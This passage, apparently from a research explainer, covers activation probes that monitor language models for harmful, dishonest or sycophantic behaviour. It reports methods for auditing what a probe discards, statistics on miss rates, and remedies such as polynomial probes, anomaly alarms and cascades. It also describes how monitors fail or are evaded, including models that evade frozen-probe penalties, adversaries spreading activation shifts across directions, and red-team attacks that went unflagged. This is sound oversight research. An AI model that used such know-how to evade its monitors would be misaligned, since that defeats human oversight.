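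Nanda worries most about probes that developers repeatedly refit during training, because refitting penalizes every readable form of a concept in turn. The small network above behaved as he fears, but the language models of Libon and colleagues did not, even though the researchers updated the probes after every step. New linear probes for harmfulness had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 after training, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before, and those for dishonesty had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. With frozen probes, the models evaded the penalty and remained harmful, so banning refitting would also have a drawback.

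The results may differ because the small network's task rewarded use of the unwanted feature, while nothing in the harmfulness training rewarded harmful answers. In the closest language-model test of both conditions together, Fel and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on preference data that normally makes it more sycophantic, while penalizing its answers' dependence on a sycophancy direction. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe still separated the classes perfectly. This is encouraging, but the penalty lets a model keep representing sycophancy as long as its answers don't depend on it, so it puts less pressure on the model to change that representation.

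A refitted probe can also pass validation and then fail under a different prompt. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared a frozen truth probe with a refitted one on one model under different prompts. In one case, both scored 1.000 on validation trials with an ally. On the same trials with a rival, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. The validation data could not distinguish the two probes, as with harmfulness and refusal in the earlier example. Refitting also requires labeled examples, which a developer won't have for a bad tendency that nobody has noticed.

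The dispute matters more as other monitors weaken. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models write out less of their reasoning, developers will depend more on their activations, and damaging the probes that read those activations will do more harm.

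Another option is to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for written reasoning that is informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information. The reward uses no labels or monitor, so there is no particular detector to evade. It made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of which had been trained against a monitor. Doing the same for activations seems harder. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* used training to move activations toward what a probe could reconstruct from them. This removed the content the probe couldn't recover, and newly trained probes lost accuracy too.

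## How can a developer test whether a monitor has lost something?

A developer can test sufficiency directly by training one predictor on the monitor's numbers and another on those numbers plus the rest of the activation, then checking whether the second predicts better.

### Comparing two predictors

1. Fix the label, the layer, the token positions and the mix of inputs, since sufficiency depends on all of them.
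2. Collect labeled cases that the monitor has not trained on, and split them into a fitting set and a test set. Keep related conversations on the same side of the split.
3. On the fitting set, fit a curve that turns the monitor's score into a probability of unsafe behavior. The curve should be free to bend, since the risk may be high at both ends of the score.
4. Fit a richer predictor, the reader, on the score and the whole activation together.
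5. Compute the average log loss of each predictor on the test set, and subtract the reader's from the curve's.

Half of the sample can consist of unsafe cases even if they are rare in deployment, because oversampling them doesn't change which projections are sufficient. With a realistic mix, the gap would be tiny. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe, even a monitor that ignored the activation could lose at most 0.008 nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural, and equals 1.44 bits.)

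*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) explains why the reader gets the score as well as the activation. If the monitor is a neural network and the reader is linear, a reader given only the activation might predict worse than the monitor because it can't reproduce the network's calculation, even if it picks up something the monitor lacks. With the score as an input, the reader only has to supply what is missing. In the language model RoBERTa, comparing readers of later layers with a reader of the input layer suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. When the later-layer readers also received the input layer's activations, the information that the input layer lacked turned out to persist much deeper.

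### What the gap means

Suppose half the test cases are unsafe, and the log loss is 0.30 nats for the curve and 0.24 for the reader. Guessing 50% every time would give a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so the score removes 0.39 nats of uncertainty and the reader removes 0.45. The difference is 0.06 nats, or 13% of the amount the reader removes.

The information lost is the difference in loss between the best possible predictors, which these two may not be. Apart from sampling error, the best possible loss from the activation is no higher than the reader's 0.24, so if the curve is close to optimal, the monitor discarded at least about 0.06 nats. A poor reader makes the audit underestimate the discarded information, while a poor curve makes it overestimate. For example, if a better curve would bring 0.30 down to 0.26, the audit would be evidence of only 0.02 nats discarded. A curve in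 one variable is easy to fit, which makes this overestimate easier to avoid.

A gap of zero shows only that this reader found nothing. A linear reader would miss a label that depends on x₁x₂, and a quadratic one would miss x₁x₂x₃. A more flexible reader needs more data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate of usable information from n examples is off by at most

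4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

where R measures how easily the family of predictors fits random noise and B is the largest log loss it can incur. With B = 5, δ = 0.025 and n = 10,000, the second term alone is 0.27 nats, more than four times the gap above.

That bound covers the worst case, in which the same data are used to fit and score the predictor. Separate test data usually give a much more precise comparison of two fitted predictors. If the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across cases, 2,000 test cases give a standard error of 0.011 nats. This calculation becomes unreliable when the true average difference is zero, because the two predictors have nearly the same loss on every case. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in their dimension test by scoring the two predictors on test sets that only partly overlap.

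A developer can check whether a zero gap is good evidence that the monitor has lost nothing by creating a known loss and seeing whether the audit detects it. For example, they could relabel as unsafe the 2% of cases that lie furthest along some discarded direction, then repeat the audit. If the reader doesn't detect this planted signal, its failure to detect a real one is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

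### Where the loss arises

For a linear probe, the score is the only number the monitor keeps, so the whole gap comes from discarded directions. For other monitors, the developer can add intermediate predictors. Here is a made-up example:

| Input to the predictor | Log loss | What the improvement over the previous row means |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's score | 0.30 | |
| All k numbers the monitor keeps | 0.28 | The monitor combined its numbers badly |
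| Whole activation | 0.24 | The evidence lay in discarded directions |
| Activations from several layers | 0.21 | One layer was not enough |

Unlike an AUROC table, this separates the possible explanations for a miss, such as the probe's failure on "responsible money laundering". In this example, better training on the same k numbers could gain 0.02 nats, but gaining another 0.04 would require new directions.

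The average also doesn't show which cases account for the gap. Suppose 20 of 2,000 test cases involve a kind of fraud, and the curve gives each a 5% chance of being unsafe while the reader gives each 90%. Each case adds ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 nats to the total difference, so together they add 0.029 to the average. A slight improvement on every case could add just as much without changing any verdict. The developer should therefore read the cases on which the two predictors differ most.

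Some of those cases will have wrong labels. Alfano and colleagues looked at passages from harmful sessions that their probe had flagged but their labeling system had marked harmless, and many seemed to be harmful. Conversely, if a language model supplied the labels, part of the gap may come from the reader predicting that model's mistakes.

### Comparing cases with the same score

If a monitor's score is sufficient, the rest of the activation doesn't help distinguish safe from unsafe cases with the same score. To test this, a developer can group cases with similar scores and train a classifier to separate safe from unsafe cases within each group, using only the part of the activation that the monitor discards. If the classifier's AUROC on new cases within these groups is clearly above 0.5, the monitor has lost safety-relevant information.

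The bands are essential. In the earlier example with two correlated entries, a new probe still had an AUROC of 0.63 after a developer deleted the one sufficient direction, but it would have an AUROC of 0.5 among cases with the same score.

To check whether a result is due to chance, the developer can shuffle the labels within each band, retrain the classifier, and do this 99 times. If nothing is lost, the real AUROC will beat all 99 shuffled ones only one time in 100. Shuffling doesn't help if the bands are too wide, because unsafe cases then still score higher within a band and the discarded part may be correlated with the score. If an effect disappears with narrower bands, it was probably caused by the bands being too wide.

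### How much a clean test can show

A developer can also count how many unsafe cases the monitor misses. If a monitor misses 1% of unsafe cases, the chance that it catches all of 300 independent ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect result on 300 cases is therefore consistent with a miss rate of about 1%. If the monitor misses none of n cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 unsafe cases with no misses.

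A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise many in use. One language model that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate reached 0.12%, which would be 1,200 false alarms per million sessions.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but rewordings of the same request are not, so 300 rewordings of ten requests are closer to ten independent cases than to 300. The 6,282 test sessions for the Beam probe formed 3,619 groups of related conversations, so the researchers resampled whole groups when they estimated their errors.

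### Unfamiliar kinds of unsafe behavior

A developer can leave one kind of unsafe behavior out of the monitor's training and measure recall on it, because testing on familiar kinds doesn't show how the monitor handles an unfamiliar one. The developer can then fit the predictors in the table above with that kind included. If the k numbers are now enough to detect it, the monitor had kept the evidence and only needed more varied training data.

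Kramár and colleagues report error rates that show how much results can differ between kinds of attack. The next table gives the rates for the probe with attention over short windows. All the attacks in the table seek help with hacking.

| Attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
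| Conversations that turn harmful over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests that a language model worked into a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and the language model did equally well on direct requests, so a developer who tested only those would have had no reason to prefer either. On the last two kinds, the probe missed evidence that was in the text. The activations may not have contained that evidence in a readable form, so the developer would need to run the log-loss comparison to check.

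Synthetic data can also be too easy. When set to flag 1% of harmless validation sessions, the Beam probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from the researchers' synthetic campaign but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. The researchers also replayed attacks on Beam by an outside red team's agent. At a looser 5% threshold, the probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%, but for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors, at least one successful attack still went unflagged. The agent had no feedback from the probe, so an agent that could adapt to the probe might evade it more often.

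### Does the probe read the intended property?

A log-loss audit can't detect that a probe relies on the wrong cue if that cue predicts the label perfectly in the audit's data, because the probe's score is then sufficient and the gap is zero.

One audit examined a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the auditor deleted a single tag in the prompt that marked the user as free-tier. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The auditor concluded that the probe was detecting the tag, not the model's belief.

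The experiment shows that the probe depended on the tag, but the conclusion goes too far. The tag was the model's only evidence of whether it was being monitored, so even a perfect belief probe would have fallen to 0.50 without it. A better test would convey the same fact in other words, or put the tag in a prompt where it implies nothing about monitoring.

Devbunova (2026) used a design of this kind in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Probes for "evaluation awareness" are meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova varied the two separately, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

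| Prompts | Correct answer | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | Test | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | Not a test | 0% | 0% |
| User requests rewritten in benchmark format | Not a test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize the benchmark format. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, barely changed its classifications. It is less certain whether the new training worked, because the conversational test prompts were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset. The new probe may have learned to recognize that dataset instead of the purpose of a prompt.

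The same remedy works in a more controlled setting. In the main experiment of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model learned to tell an ally a secret bit and to tell a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer always agree, so a probe trained only on ally trials can't separate the two. On rival trials, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial had 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, but a shortage of data would push the first probe's AUROC toward 0.5, not zero. The drawback is that the developer needs labeled examples of deception.

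Hollinsworth and colleagues test for a model's own belief in another way. They keep only multiple-choice questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then add a hint that pushes it toward a different answer. They sample each hinted prompt up to 16 times to get one answer that matches the model's earlier belief and one that contradicts it. Both answers follow the same prompt, so a probe can't use the prompt's wording to tell them apart.

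### Comparing the remedies

If an audit does find a loss, the best remedy depends on where the loss arose.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| More directions | More labeled examples | Evidence absent from the layer |
| Polynomial probe | More weights to fit | Evidence lost before the probe, as by averaging over tokens |
| Scheduled refitting | Labeled examples for each new model | Behavior that nobody has labeled |
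| Alarm for unusual discarded values | Review of harmless oddities | Unsafe cases with ordinary values |
| Cascade with a larger monitor | Extra computing for doubtful cases | Cases that the first stage confidently passes |

Adding directions to a monitor can't remove information, but its probe has to learn a weight for each one. Suppose unsafe cases average 3 higher than safe cases along one direction, 63 other directions are irrelevant, and every direction has variance 1. A developer has only 20 unsafe examples and uses the estimated difference in means as the weights. At 90% recall, the one-direction monitor flags 4.3% of safe cases and the 64-direction monitor flags 9.7%, because chance differences among the 20 examples give the irrelevant directions some weight. With 1,000 unsafe examples, the 64-direction monitor flags only 4.4% of safe cases.

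The way a monitor combines its directions matters too. Kramár and colleagues raised the number of attention heads from 10 to 20 in two versions of a probe. In the version that adds up each head's highest value over all tokens, the share of long harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.9% to 6.5%. In the version that averages over short windows first, it stayed at about 1%. When a probe sums maximums, each extra head can add an extreme value from anywhere in a very long prompt.

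**Polynomial probes.** Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add powers of weighted sums to a linear probe:

score = b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64, so the probe reads up to 1 + 4 × 64 = 257 directions. For an activation with 5,120 entries, it has about 1.3 million weights, compared with 5,121 for a linear probe. The squares are enough to represent the product that defeated linear probes, since

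x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]

and cubes can represent x₁x₂x₃ in a similar way.

The gains on real data were small. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful prompts, using most of a dataset of about 87,000 examples. On the test set, the polynomial probe's F1 score was higher than the linear probe's by 0.04 to 1.35 points out of 100, depending on the model. All the probes scored between 95 and 99 on validation data but between 83 and 89 on the test set, so the change in data lowered scores far more than the linear form did. The polynomial probe had a clearer advantage on a separate set of real user messages, where it caught 82% of harmful messages against the linear probe's 79% and raised false alarms on 8.0% of harmless ones against 12.5%. It also caught all of another 200 harmful prompts, though by the 3/n rule its true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The researchers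 expect polynomial probes to need stronger regularization on small datasets to prevent overfitting.

**Scheduled refitting.** Refitting after a model update recovered nearly all the lost AUROC in Duan's tests, but a developer should also keep the old probe. In the earlier comparison from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the frozen probe did far better than the refitted one, with an AUROC of at least 0.875 on each of 14 system prompts. The ranking reversed on a task where the model had to infer the secret bit: a frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted ones reached 1.000. Running both probes and labeling the cases where they disagree would help the developer find out which to trust.

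**Alarms for unusual values.** If an adversary pushes an activation far along a direction the monitor discards, an alarm for unusual values in the discarded part may detect it. Suppose a linear probe discards 5,119 independent directions, each scaled to variance 1 on ordinary traffic. The squared values along these directions have an average sum of 5,119, with a standard deviation of 101, so an alarm set at about 5,360 would flag 1% of ordinary cases. A move of 20 standard deviations along one direction adds 400 to the sum and would trigger the alarm about 93% of the time, while a move of 10 adds 100 and would trigger it about 9% of the time.

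Checking each direction separately works better for such concentrated moves. An alarm for any value beyond 4.8 standard deviations also flags about 1% of ordinary cases, and it would almost always catch the move of 10 standard deviations. But an adversary could spread the same move evenly over 100 directions, at one standard deviation each, and usually avoid both alarms. Real activations are not normally distributed, so a developer would have to set the cutoffs from stored traffic, which requires no labels.

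These alarms do little to detect ordinary losses. In the two-route example, x₂ exceeds 1.5 in 6.7% of cases, so a value that makes the behavior unsafe is too common to stand out. A harmless new language or file format might also set off many alarms.

A cascade uses the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high and sends the other cases to a larger monitor. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. They also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Oldfield and colleagues build a cascade inside one polynomial probe, which computes the higher-order terms only when the lower-order ones leave the verdict uncertain. It often matched the full polynomial while using not many more weights per prompt than a linear probe.

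The larger monitor should be better at the cases it receives, but it may not be. On long agent sessions, Kimi K3 caught far fewer harmful passages than the Beam probe, so a system that raised an alarm only when both flagged a passage could catch no more than Kimi K3's 72.7%. Kimi K3 would be a more useful second stage on isolated requests. At the stricter threshold, it flagged 0.13% of harmless requests, compared with the probe's 2.0%, though it also caught fewer harmful ones (57.6% against 67.6%).

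A cascade also misses any unsafe conversation that its first stage confidently passes. If the probe scores 20% of unsafe conversations as clearly safe, even a perfect second stage can catch only the other 80%. A developer can look for these misses by sending a random sample of low-scoring conversations to the larger monitor, but the sample has to be large. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are unsafe, and 200 of those are among the 920,000 that the probe passes. A 1% sample of the passed conversations would contain about 9,200 conversations, of which two would be unsafe on average.
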